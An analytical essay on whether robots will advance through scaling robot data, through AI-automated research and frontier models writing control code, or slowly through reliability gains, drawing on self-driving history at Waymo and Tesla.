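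By October the range of jobs was much wider. The examples in Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) include an autonomous wheel loader in Utah that fills dump trucks without an operator on board, and a two-armed robot that smooths the edges of parts for its own assembly. Almond, which makes the second robot, achieved this after four days of work with Physical Intelligence's trial service. The early customers all made improvements by collecting demonstrations, training the model, testing it on the robot and using the failures to decide what to record next. Some also had trouble with network connections, because most of the robots were running the model over the internet.

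### What happens when every robot repeats the same job

In *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, Paxton doubts that working robots supply much useful data. Paxton says most real jobs need a success rate of at least 97%, and often 99.9%. The easiest way to reach it is to restrict the job so that the same objects arrive in the same place, but then the robot sees almost nothing that would help it with another job. As the robot improves, it also fails less often, so it takes longer to collect the examples that would fix its remaining mistakes. Paxton mentions that a Xiaomi robot fitting nuts in a car factory took about four months to go from 90.2% to 98%.

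Ultra's figure can show how serious this is. Suppose a company starts with 100 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, and doubles the fleet annually. At first a person has to take over 3.6% of the time, and these corrections are the most useful recordings. The last column assumes the robots need help half as often each year as the year before.

| Year | Robots | Hours recorded | Hours of correction at a constant 3.6% | Hours of correction if the need for help halves yearly |
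|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400,000 | 14,400 | 14,400 |
| 2 | 200 | 800,000 | 28,800 | 14,400 |
| 3 | 400 | 1,600,000 | 57,600 | 14,400 |
| 4 | 800 | 3,200,000 | 115,200 | 14,400 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 6,400,000 | 230,400 | 14,400 |

The fleet records 12.4 million hours in five years, about 25 times as many as GEN-1 learned from. If customers stop buying after the first year, it records only 2 million. But the supply of corrections stays flat if the robots improve as fast as the fleet grows. A robot can use the hours without corrections to practise working faster, but it learns very little from its ten-thousandth identical parcel.

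New jobs are the solution to this, because a robot makes many mistakes when it starts one. Paxton thinks homes are the best source, since no two are alike and remote operators at companies such as Weave and 1X can take over when a robot gets stuck. Physical Intelligence is trying to get variety from many customers. Each wheel loader or packing robot may do one thing all day, but a model trained on data from all of them learns from a wide range of work. This depends on $k$, because customers have to let Physical Intelligence train on their recordings, and some may prefer to keep those recordings from competitors.

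Generalist needs the flywheel less for variety because it can pay people to record whatever activities it wants. Paxton suggests something similar for companies whose robots do repetitive work: employing a good team to find new tasks. Deployed robots would then mainly supply corrections, which have to come from mistakes made by the company's own robots. Paxton expects the growing number of robots to solve the problem eventually if they do interesting work and their owners share the data, but he thinks it might take a while.

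### Levine's case against substitutes

The companies in this camp disagree about what data to use in the first, broad stage of training. In the essay *Sporks of AGI*, Levine argues against relying on substitutes for robot data, such as simulation, videos of people and recordings from handheld grippers. He compares these substitutes to a spork, which is part spoon and part fork but not very good as either.

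Levine argues that a substitute for robot data helps only where it overlaps with what the robot will encounter. Engineers can increase the overlap, for instance by making a handheld device resemble the robot's gripper. But a more powerful model is better at distinguishing the substitute from real robot data, so it may learn to behave differently in each case. Hiding the differences from the model would also hide information it needs to generalize. Levine concludes that substitutes can supplement a large stock of robot data but can't replace it.

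Levine also told Patel that he thinks a model already trained to control robots could get more out of video and simulation. He compared this to watching sport on television for a year before having to play tennis. A viewer will waste much of the year unless they know from the start that they will have to play, and so watch for the right things.

Patel also asked him why Physical Intelligence didn't hire a hundred times as many operators. He said more of the same data would teach a robot more tasks, but making it fast, reliable and good at handling unusual cases might take different data. The company was still working out which kind.

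Generalist's results are the best evidence against him. GEN-1's broad training included no robot data, yet an hour of robot data per task was enough for 99% success on several tasks. GEN-1.5's training included no simulated data, but for some tasks it could be given a demonstration recorded in a simulator and then do the task on a real robot. This shouldn't have worked if stronger models always treated substitute data as separate from the real world. Dyna Robotics (2026) has moved even further from robot data. In the broad stage, it trained DYNA-2 on over a million hours of egocentric video, which the company equates to 170 years of waking life.

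Levine could reply that these successes are on fairly simple tasks, and that a person using a handheld gripper is already similar to a robot with grippers. His own company, Physical Intelligence, also uses substitutes. It trained π0.7 partly on human data, and in December 2025 it published work on how the ability to learn from human video emerges as robot models scale. This fits his view of substitutes as a supplement, but it also suggests that they become more useful as models improve.

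Much of this dispute is therefore about how much robot data is enough. One reader commented under Levine's essay that tennis players can get quite strong on drills alone before they face a good opponent. Another pointed out that the answer may change with the hardware, because a robot with dexterous hands is more like a person than like today's robots with two-fingered grippers. If robots get such hands, recordings of people could become more useful for training than much of the robot data that companies are collecting now.

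## The view that automated AI research will let robots learn from little data

Goldberg and Levine both think robots probably need at least as much data as language models did, and disagree mainly about how to collect it. Forethought accepts that estimate for today's algorithms, but predicts in its September 2026 report that AI systems will invent much better algorithms before anyone has to collect that much data.

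### From automated research to human-like learning

Forethought divides the coming years into three phases. In the first, developers keep scaling until AI systems match people at AI research, meaning that a company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its staff. In the second, a "software intelligence explosion", AI systems improve their own software, which makes them better at research, while the number of chips in data centres barely grows. In the third, AI systems learn the thousands of other jobs in the economy, including physical ones.

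Most of the need for physical data falls in the third phase. Forethought doesn't expect researchers to run out of data in the second phase, because better software means getting the same abilities from less computation and data, and they can reuse the same data in every experiment.

Forethought expects AI to match or beat people's sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill, by the end of the second phase. Today's language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime, according to a footnote in Forethought's newsletter version.

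Forethought sees four ways to close the gap. Researchers could find better ways to train a network from scratch, though Forethought is unsure about this one. They could improve in-context learning, where a model learns a skill from examples in its input without changing its parameters, as GEN-1.5 does with a single demonstration. AI systems could also turn a little real data into a lot of synthetic data, or search for an entirely new approach.

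Larger networks alone probably won't be enough. Dwarkesh Patel considers the idea that they might be, since the brain has about 100 trillion synapses and frontier models have perhaps 5 trillion parameters. The difficulty is that in the usual scaling law for language models,

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

the number of parameters $N$ and the amount of data $D$ reduce the error separately. Suppose the last two terms start out equal. Even an infinitely large network would only remove the parameter term, which lets the data term double without raising the error. If $b$ is about 0.3, a typical value for language models, this cuts the data needed by a factor of ten, when the gap is at least 100,000. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* also concludes that AI will probably need new paradigms, and reports that Forethought's Tom Davidson thinks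 this will happen quickly.

### Why a learning algorithm might transfer when a network doesn't

AI systems would develop these methods mostly on digital problems, and a method that works for writing code might fail for folding laundry. Forethought answers this objection by distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the same learning algorithm, AlphaZero, mastered both games. Engineers designed the Transformer, the architecture behind language models, to process text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control.

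Forethought gives human learning as one example. Evolution shaped it for hunting on the savanna, yet the same brain can learn string theory. AI companies could do better than evolution because they can deliberately look for learning methods that transfer to new tasks. They would develop a method on some digital tasks, test it on very different digital tasks and a few physical ones, and repeat until it transferred well.

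The distinction is sound, and robotics already supports it, since the newest robot policies borrow their architecture and much of their training from language models. But these policies also need a lot of data. A learner needs less data when it starts with good assumptions about what it is learning, and assumptions that help with writing code may not help with handling cloth. The order in the savanna example is also the reverse of what AI companies would attempt with robots. Evolution shaped seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years before abstract thought appeared, while AI companies would start with abstract work and hope that skill at movement follows. Testing on physical tasks would show whether it does, but those tests take time on real robots.

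### Three hundred years of experience in four months

Even a learner as efficient as a person needs to see the work. Forethought's figure of 300 years of experience per job assumes that 1,000 people record their screens and wear head cameras for four months:

$$1{,}000 \text{ people} \times \tfrac{4}{12} \text{ year} \approx 333 \text{ years of experience}$$

At 40 hours a week, each job would yield nearly 700,000 hours of recordings, more than GEN-1 learned from in total. Someone who learns a trade in three years uses about a hundredth of that, so an AI system could learn a hundred times less efficiently than an apprentice and still have enough data. The real margin is somewhat smaller, because an apprentice starts with about twenty years' experience of using their hands.

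Covering 1,000 different jobs would take a million people. They would produce about 79,000 years of recordings, counting every 24 hours of recording as a day, which is close to the 100,000 years that Goldberg says robots lack. So Forethought's plan still requires large-scale data collection. Four months would be enough only if the whole world cooperated.

Where companies compete hard, Forethought guesses, AI systems will need no more than a year after the software intelligence explosion to learn most of the work. It concedes several delays:

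- Data shortages might significantly delay the first phase, because developers may need special training data for many different parts of AI research.
- New techniques arrive without the millions of human-written explanations and programs from which models learned the old ones.
- Once training data is better than anything human experts can produce, AI systems have to create still better data from scratch.
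- Some skills are specific to one role, so an AI system would have to shadow the one person who does it.

Forethought expects the second and third problems to slow every step of the explosion without stopping it from accelerating. In its example, one step takes six months instead of four, and the next takes one and a half months instead of one. It would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time the explosion takes.

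A reader who commented on the newsletter version suspects that the explosion can't start without roughly human sample efficiency, because good judgement about research requires keeping up with a changing field. If that's right, the argument is close to circular. Human researchers would have to find the efficient learning method before the explosion could start, and robots couldn't learn from little data until they did.

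### Michael's ways around robot data

In her August 2026 essay, *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress*, Amelia Michael makes a case that doesn't require an intelligence explosion. She observes that better chatbots haven't usually led to better robots. Robot policies contain small vision-language models (3 billion parameters in Physical Intelligence's π0 and 7 billion in Figure's Helix) that identify objects and interpret commands. These models already do that job well enough, so a stronger one doesn't necessarily improve the robot's movements.

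Michael thinks this could change once frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) pass some threshold. They might control robots themselves, though they would probably leave the fastest adjustments to smaller policies at first, since a humanoid needs hundreds to thousands of corrections a second to stay upright. They might also build simulations that model friction and contact accurately, use existing video to infer movements it doesn't directly specify, or invent better training methods. Any of these could make robots improve suddenly, and forecasts based on the amount of robot data would then underestimate progress.

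She doesn't consider this certain. Coding agents, which write, run and correct programs on their own, were already very useful in neighbouring fields but hadn't yet dramatically accelerated robotics. Michael took this as possible evidence that robots simply need more physical data. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which Claude helped Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise get more done with a robot dog than a team that had only the internet. This help was useful but hardly transformed the field. Much of the best evidence against her caveat appeared in the three months after she wrote.

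### Frontier models at the controls

In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave a frontier model direct control of a robot arm at Apple. Their system, AMP1, supplies camera images and lets the model write code that moves the arm. It includes no demonstrations and no ready-made skills for grasping or placing. Across twelve tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 physical trials. Two policies trained on robot data, FLUX 3 Action and π0.5, succeeded in 49 and 30. When the gripper couldn't pick up a book lying flat on the table, the model first pushed the book to the edge.

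The comparison was slightly unfair because only AMP1 could restart the arm after a collision stopped it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that AI systems write for physical machines, reports that AMP1 still succeeded 94 times without this ability.

The choice of model affected AMP1's performance most. On 120 simulated tasks, it succeeded 35% of the time with Opus 4.5 and 83% with Opus 5.5. The survey reports an even larger gain for ASPIRE, a system that writes and repairs control programs. Its success rate in a simulated nut-assembly task rose from 9% to 98% when Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.6 with nothing else changed. For systems like these, a new model can now bring a large improvement with no new robot data, although Michael had written that new frontier models rarely improve robots.

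AMP1 also learned quickly from practice. Bagherieh and colleagues let the model keep notes on what had worked as it practised each of 42 simulated two-armed tasks, which raised its success rate from 26% to 84%. It reached 58% when it attempted each task only once, one after another. The model's parameters never changed, so this is an early form of the in-context learning that Forethought expects to improve.

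But the approach is slow. A successful physical trial took 280 seconds on average, including 211 seconds of model reasoning. The trained policies took about a minute or less when they succeeded, though mostly on easier tasks. Bagherieh and colleagues say their approach isn't practical yet, but they expect this to change, citing estimates that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold a year. However, a humanoid that is losing its balance has to react in less than a second.

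### What coding agents built for physical robots

Coding agents can avoid this wait by doing their reasoning in advance. In *SimEX*, Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a picture of a workspace and had it build a rough simulation. The agent invented practice tasks, looked for weaknesses in its own control code and fixed them. It then had five attempts at each task on the physical robot, about ten minutes in all. After each attempt, it corrected the simulation where necessary and tested several fixes there before using the robot again.

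*RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from one physical demonstration of each task. Agents rebuilt the scene in simulation, replayed the demonstration there to check that it still worked, and then practised. In PyRUA-DataFarm, which the survey describes, an agent rebuilds the task and writes an expert controller, and the successful simulated runs become training data for a π0.5 policy. In *HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote the simulated task, the training code and the reward function, which scores each attempt in reinforcement learning.

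| System | What it needed from the physical world | Success on physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| SimEX | A picture of the workspace and five trials per task | 26 of 30 |
| RESET | One demonstration per task | 223 of 280 |
| PyRUA-DataFarm | One calibration run per task | 93 of 100 |
| HARBOR | Some recordings of the robot moving | 78 of 120 with three simulators, 3 of 40 with a fourth |

The SimEX tasks included folding a towel, which worked in 8 of 10 trials even though the simulated cloth was crude. The best competing method succeeded in only 3 of the 30 trials. PyRUA-DataFarm compared simulated data with the same number of teleoperated recordings. Policies trained on the teleoperated recordings succeeded in 84 of 100 trials, but in only 46 under an unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured light. Policies trained on simulated data succeeded in 87 under those unfamiliar conditions. Setting up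 a task cost an average of $21 in model use, and each further recording cost 80 cents. However, π0.5 had already learned from a lot of robot data, so the simulation replaced only the last part of its training data.

Simulations can still mislead. A policy for lifting a box never failed in HARBOR's fourth simulator but worked in only 2 of 10 physical trials. Agents can find some of these problems by trying to make each other's work fail. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) reports that adding an adversary to simulated practice raised physical success from 40% to 100% on the original task, and from 0% to 85% when the researchers disturbed the task. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), coding agents built 25 simulations of economically valuable work, and an adversarial agent found a real defect in about three quarters of them.

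Agents have made less progress with existing video. In the Video2World test, coding agents had to write a working simulation of what happened in a video of a person or robot. According to the survey, the best agent succeeded on 25.5% of the tasks, compared with 58.8% for a reference that people helped build using extra information.

Agents can improve training methods too. An agent called RoboCoach rewrote the training code for several policies, which then succeeded 68% of the time on physical robots, compared with 51% for reference policies prepared on the same budget. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) let agents run experiments on physical robots after people had helped set up automatic resets and success checks. The agents reached 99% success on tasks such as fitting pins into 4-millimetre holes, but this figure allows up to eight retries. If attempts were independent, a robot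 that succeeded 44% of the time would also reach 99% over eight tries.

By December 2026, Michael's caveat no longer applied to short tabletop tasks in laboratories. But none of these experiments involved a robot working for a customer, and most of the tasks used rigid objects and simple grippers.

### Touch and practice

Head cameras don't record force, and force can matter a great deal. In an experiment called FORCA, which the survey describes, the same model wrote control programs for a robot arm with and without access to force readings. With the readings, the arm opened a drawer and turned a door handle in all 10 trials of each task. Without them, it opened the drawer 4 times and turned the handle once.

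This objection to Forethought's plan is weaker than it may seem. The readings in FORCA came from the robot itself, so a robot with force sensors might learn how hard to push by practising, as a person does after watching a video. If that isn't enough, some of the 1,000 people could wear gloves that measure force, which would make the recordings more expensive but wouldn't add decades to the plan.

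Practice on each body is harder to avoid. Sun and colleagues ran the programs from their first robot unchanged on three others. On a robot with similar arms, five of the eight programs worked. On a third robot none did, and on a Unitree G1 humanoid only one ever worked, in 18% of trials. After each robot practised in the shared simulation, average success was 80% on the third robot and 77% on the humanoid. *RoboEvo²* (2026) reports only small losses when skills move between robots without further practice, using new control interfaces, but all the robots had two arms and were simulated.

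Robots have an advantage over people here, because every robot of the same design can use what one has learned. Much of the practice can also happen in simulation. But the physical humanoid succeeded in 13 of 40 trials, compared with 84% on the same tasks in simulation, because its body shifted whenever its arms moved and the simulation had left this out. So even a very efficient learner would need some time on each new type of robot, though hours or days might be enough.

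### Hardware, tests and reluctant companies

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that forecasts of an intelligence explosion overlook robot hardware. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 and the Shadow dexterous hand 4. The British research agency ARIA is funding work on new touch sensors and artificial muscles. Powerful AI could suggest materials and designs for these, but someone would still have to make them and test whether they survive a month of heavy use.

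One reader replied that people learn to operate an unfamiliar teleoperated robot within hours, and that a sufficiently advanced AI should be at least as good. The reader remembered a video, probably at least ten years old, of a teleoperated robot folding sheets and clearing a table. If a skilled operator can already do a job through a robot, the missing part is software, which automated research might supply quickly. Otherwise, the robot may need better hands or sensors.

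Testing on robots would also remain slower than testing in a data centre. Inference Magazine points out that an AI researcher can check a new language model inside a computer but has to try a new robot algorithm on a robot. In ENPIRE, all three coding agents learned to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two of them failed with the physical block. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time needed from about five hours to two, but raised total robot time to sixteen hours. More robots would therefore speed up research, but with diminishing returns.

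Forethought expects many companies to refuse at first to let their staff make the recordings, because an AI company could sell what it learned to their competitors. It thinks high payments or exclusive agreements would persuade most of them, though exclusive agreements would slow learning because nobody could pool the data.

Forethought also gives an example of how bargaining can fail. Three sandwich companies earn $1 a year each. If all three share their data, the industry earns $9. If only two share, the industry earns $5, but the third company becomes the scarce supplier and takes $4. That is more than the $3 it would get from an equal split of the $9, so the deal may collapse even though all three would gain from it. Employees may also resist training their replacements, and privacy law could add delays in heavily regulated industries.

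### What forecasts of rapid robot growth assume

Forethought's one-year forecast is about when AI learns to do most work in competitive industries, but physical work also requires building robots. Suppose manufacturers make 100,000 suitable robots in the first year and double their output every year after that. Even with perfect software from the start, they would need ten years to build 100 million, or about six years if output quadrupled annually.

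A forecast of rapid growth therefore depends most on whether existing robot designs are good enough. If they are, better software could make the robots already in use much more valuable within months, and growth would then depend on how fast factories expand. Recording force data and practicing on new robot bodies would add months at most. But if the work requires better hands, engineers would have to develop and test them before factories could mass-produce them, which could add years.

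Another reader of Inference Magazine expects growth to speed up gradually. At first, people would do the physical work of building factories and improving robots. Better robots would then take over more of that work, until they could expand production without human help. Automated research could shorten every round of this loop. But computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that feedback from the real world limits how fast even very capable AI can improve.

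## The view that reliability is the limit, and the record of self-driving cars

In 2014 Andrej Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in a Google self-driving car. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was nearly ready. He led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, and in October 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that self-driving was still nowhere near done. Demonstrations no longer impress him, because they are easy compared with the work that follows.

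He calls that work a "march of nines", because each tenfold cut in failures adds a nine to the success rate and takes about as much effort as the one before. By his rough count, Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. He expects the same in any field where failures do serious damage, including some kinds of software.

If he is right, companies will still need years to get from a good video to a good product, even after the shortage of robot data ends. Driving is a good test of his view because driving data was never as scarce as data on handling objects.

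### How many nines a car needs

Suppose a demonstration car completes nine out of ten 10-mile trips without a serious mistake, which is about one mistake per 100 miles. Human drivers crash 4.06 times per million miles, or about once every 250,000 miles, according to an independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). To match them, the car has to make 2,500 times fewer serious mistakes, which takes

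$$\log_{10}(2{,}500) \approx 3.4 \text{ nines}$$

At two or three nines every five years, that would take roughly six to eight and a half years. A car that began ten times worse would need only one more nine, or about two more years, so the starting point has a limited effect on the estimate. Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, six years after Karpathy's perfect drive. The close match is partly luck, but the estimate is roughly the right size.

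Equal work for each extra nine of reliability is better than more data alone would probably achieve. Under the scaling law that Generalist fitted for robots, an exponent of 0.5 would mean that cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as much data, and the next tenfold cut takes 100 times as much again. That law describes errors in predicting movements, which may not fall at the same rate as crashes. Still, it suggests that developers reach the later nines by looking for the situations that cause failures. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes software called the Critic, which searches for bad driving in the millions of miles that Waymo's cars drive each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo then retrains its models on the relevant cases.

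### Learning at the speed of traffic

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, instead attribute the slow progress to safety. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Both improve in a loop. A better car can drive in more realistic conditions, where it collects better data for improving the next version. This process took AlphaZero a few hours but took cars more than two decades, because developers could not safely make each round much bigger than the one before. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly in other work where mistakes have serious consequences, even if the underlying methods improve quickly.

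Waymo's mileage fits this account. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo took ten years to reach its first 10 million miles and one year to add the next 10 million. In the second quarter of 2026, its cars drove 50.7 million miles with no human driver, according to Lambert (2026) in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*.

But developers spent part of the two decades waiting for inventions. When Google started in 2009, software was bad at recognizing what was in a camera image, and the neural networks that changed this came into wide use only after 2012. Dwarkesh Patel raised this objection with Karpathy, saying that self-driving companies spent much of their time developing reliable perception and some common sense about unusual scenes, both of which developers now get from models trained on text and images. Bringing AI to a new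 kind of work might then be more like taking a self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

Karpathy wasn't sure how much these models provide without extra work, since they still make mistakes and have gaps. Waymo's experience partly supports both views. Waymo uses a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini to interpret scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision. But it finds such models too slow and too weak at judging space to drive the car, so a faster system does the driving.

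### From first demonstrations to half a million rides a week

Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. In autumn 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in a Google car that had no steering wheel or pedals. Forecasts were far too optimistic. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but the company had only about 1,300 in December 2026.

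Waymo's public service stayed small for several years after it opened. In May 2024 it gave 50,000 paid rides a week, and by March 2026 it gave 500,000. That is a doubling every six or seven months. In Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026), an interview from April, the company put its service at 11 cities. On 1 September it opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on the same day, which brought the total to 13 metropolitan areas, according to Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*

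Waymo aims to give a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. It could have reached this by October at its earlier growth rate, but its growth has probably slowed. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state data to estimate that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September. This was a record, and 50% more than a year earlier, but only 8% above the previous peak of 330,400 in April.

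Waymo will probably miss its target of a million rides a week by the end of the year. In April, California probably accounted for about two thirds of all Waymo rides. If that share was the same in September, the national total was about 540,000 a week, though it could be much higher if newer cities grew faster. If California stays at its September level, weekly rides in the rest of the country would have to rise from about 170,000 in April to more than 640,000 for Waymo to reach a million. The 4 million monthly trips in the title of Herger's post equal about 920,000 a week, which is hard to reconcile with the California figures.

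Reliability may not be the main reason. Waymo stopped driving on freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, and California rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August. But its cars drove 47.9% of their miles in the state that quarter without a rider, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was using cars to prepare for new areas. If Waymo has more cars than its riders need, another nine of reliability won't bring many more rides.

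### Fifty times the data, five years later

Comparing Waymo and Tesla is close to a natural experiment, because they took very different approaches to the same job. Tesla sells cars with cameras and collects data while its customers supervise the software. Waymo runs its own, much smaller fleet with more sensors on each car.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
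| Software | Several large learned models, detailed maps and a separate safety check | Mostly one learned model, from camera images to driving commands |
| Driving data, by Goldberg's estimate | About 180 million miles | About 9 billion miles |
| Public rides with no supervisor in the car | Since 2020 | Since 2026 |
| Driverless miles per week | 3.90 million (average for April to June 2026) | 558,000 (best week, to October 2026) |

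Tesla had about 50 times as much data as Waymo but started driverless service more than five years later, so having more data wasn't enough. A lack of rare events in the data doesn't explain the delay either. At the human crash rate in the independent study, Tesla's 9 billion miles would include about 37,000 crashes, and Waymo's 180 million would include about 700. Tesla may have saved recordings of only some of these crashes, but it had far more chances to see what goes wrong.

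Waymo says the problem is the kind of data being collected. It calls the plan of improving a driver-assistance system until the car can drive alone a "false summit", and says that nothing replaces miles driven with nobody at the wheel. Human supervisors usually take over before a mistake plays out, so the recording doesn't show what the car would have done next. Robots that learn by imitation have a similar problem when they drift into situations that nobody demonstrated. Waymo has an obvious interest in this argument, since its main American rival is following the approach it criticizes. Takeovers also provide useful data, as Physical Intelligence found with corrections to its robots.

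There are several other possible explanations. Waymo's cars have lidar, as Goldberg acknowledged, and radar that works through heavy rain and fog. They also use maps that show what the road looks like before they arrive. A separate onboard system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that a car can't reload the page after a mistake. Waymo also started years earlier. Tesla took on a harder problem, because it wanted software that would work on almost any road with hardware cheap enough for a family car. With only two companies to compare, nobody can say how much each difference mattered.

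Tesla's more recent growth makes its approach look better. The company began with 10 to 12 supervised cars in June 2025, and had driven 380,000 miles without a supervisor on board by late July 2026 and over a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). In August its Austin fleet seemed to be running without supervisors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In one October week Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin, more than Waymo's average of 406,000 there. Musk said that it "was never a real contest", but Lambert points out that Waymo's figure was from the spring and that Waymo still drove seven times as many driverless miles nationally.

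On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes that this total may include supervised driving. Most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states.

Karpathy told Patel that Tesla had the more scalable strategy, though he is hardly neutral. Tesla's billions of supervised miles may have done little to get it its first driverless cars but may help it expand quickly now that it has them. Judging this also requires knowing how safe the cars are, and Tesla has driven too few driverless miles to establish how often they have serious crashes. Waymo's record is much better established. The independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over more than 220 million miles.

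### Remote helpers and chosen streets

Karpathy suspects that driverless cars depend on people more than passengers realize. He thinks companies have partly just moved the driver to a remote centre, though he says he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system.

The California data show roughly how much help Waymo's cars need. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter, or about four per 100 rides and one every 206 miles. If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour and each stop took a helper five minutes, people were helping for less than 1% of the driving time. That is less than the 3.6% implied by Ultra's best-documented packing shift, and it doesn't look like remote driving. However, the count may leave out staff who watch a car without stopping it.

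The number of stops per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. Collisions fell from 291 to 201 even though the cars drove 18% more miles. California counts any contact, however minor, as a collision. So Waymo's cars got better at avoiding collisions but no better at getting through confusing situations alone.

A car that stops every 206 miles for help is far less reliable than a human at dealing with the unexpected. It can still carry passengers safely if it almost always recognizes that it needs help and stops in a safe place. This qualifies the march of nines, because Waymo needed many nines for avoiding crashes but could start a business with far fewer for everything else.

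Limiting where the cars drive reduces the problem further. Waymo and Tesla both operate inside areas they have chosen, much as Ambi's robots handle only parcels. These areas are growing quickly. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five markets within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). But a larger area doesn't always mean much more service. Tesla had only 34 cars to cover its expanded Houston area (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*).

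Self-driving isn't close to finished by Karpathy's standard, which is that people no longer need a driving licence. He also thinks Waymo's service is uneconomical. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

### Whether later companies can go faster

The same history also supports a more optimistic conclusion, that reliability delayed self-driving cars once and then stopped holding them back. Waymo took eleven years from the start of Google's project to launch a public driverless service, but it then grew from 50,000 weekly rides to 500,000 in less than two years. If robots follow the same path, their slow progress today is weak evidence of how fast they will spread later.

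Companies that started later should also need less time, if Patel is right about the advantages they now start with. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, began working on self-driving cars in 2013, four years after Google. It reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, about six months after Waymo reached that number. Pony AI, another Chinese company, and Uber plan to deploy 2,000 robotaxis in Europe. Tesla took about 14 months to go from its first supervised rides for the public to an apparently unsupervised fleet in Austin. Waymo took three and a half years for the same step, from 2017 to 2020.

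Baidu's record is the better evidence that followers can catch up, although Baidu operates under different regulations and on different roads. Tesla's 14 months are less impressive because it had already worked on self-driving for about a decade. Wayve, a London company founded in 2017, would be a clearer test. It trains a single model to drive in cities for which it has no detailed maps. If Patel is right, Wayve should need little time in each new city between its first supervised rides and routine driverless service.

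Expansion also keeps producing new problems. Waymo's cars were still meeting situations they had no script for as the company spread to 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Each new city adds unfamiliar situations, and a larger fleet meets rare ones more often. A failure that happens once in ten million miles would have turned up about once every four years at 50,000 miles a week. At Waymo's pace in spring 2026, it would turn up every two and a half weeks. That gives engineers more examples to learn from, but the public also sees more failures, even if the cars are getting safer.

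### What driving can predict about robots

Rare failures are also a problem for robots that handle objects, and speed makes it worse. At GEN-1's pace, a robot folds 2,400 boxes in an eight-hour shift, so at 99.9% reliability it would still fail two or three times per shift. To finish nine shifts out of ten without a failure, it would have to succeed about 99.996% of the time. Generalist reports 99%, which is a failure rate more than 200 times higher.

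But a warehouse robot doesn't need to work a whole shift without human help, as Ambi's parcel sorters show. A company can therefore start selling a robot at two nines (99% reliability) and add the other nines while earning money from it, whereas a driverless car needs most of its nines before it carries its first paying passenger.

Lower stakes also seem to make each nine faster to reach. The Xiaomi robot raised its success rate from 90.2% to 98% in four months, which cut its failures by a factor of 4.9, or 0.69 of a nine. At that pace, a full nine would take about six months. Tesla took 20 to 30 months for each nine under Karpathy. The comparison is rough, because the robot did one narrow job and its first nines may have been easier than later ones. But a factory can let a robot fail hundreds of times in a week and learn from every failure, which no company could responsibly do with cars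 on public roads.

In other ways driving is the easier problem. A car only has to control its steering and speed and avoid touching anything, while a robot hand has to make contact and control the force. Roads also have lanes, signs and rules designed to make drivers predictable, which kitchens lack. Karpathy points out that driving is one of thousands of things people do. A company that perfects it can sell the same skill in every city, but a general-purpose robot would have to become highly reliable at each job separately, unless reliability in one job carries over to the next.

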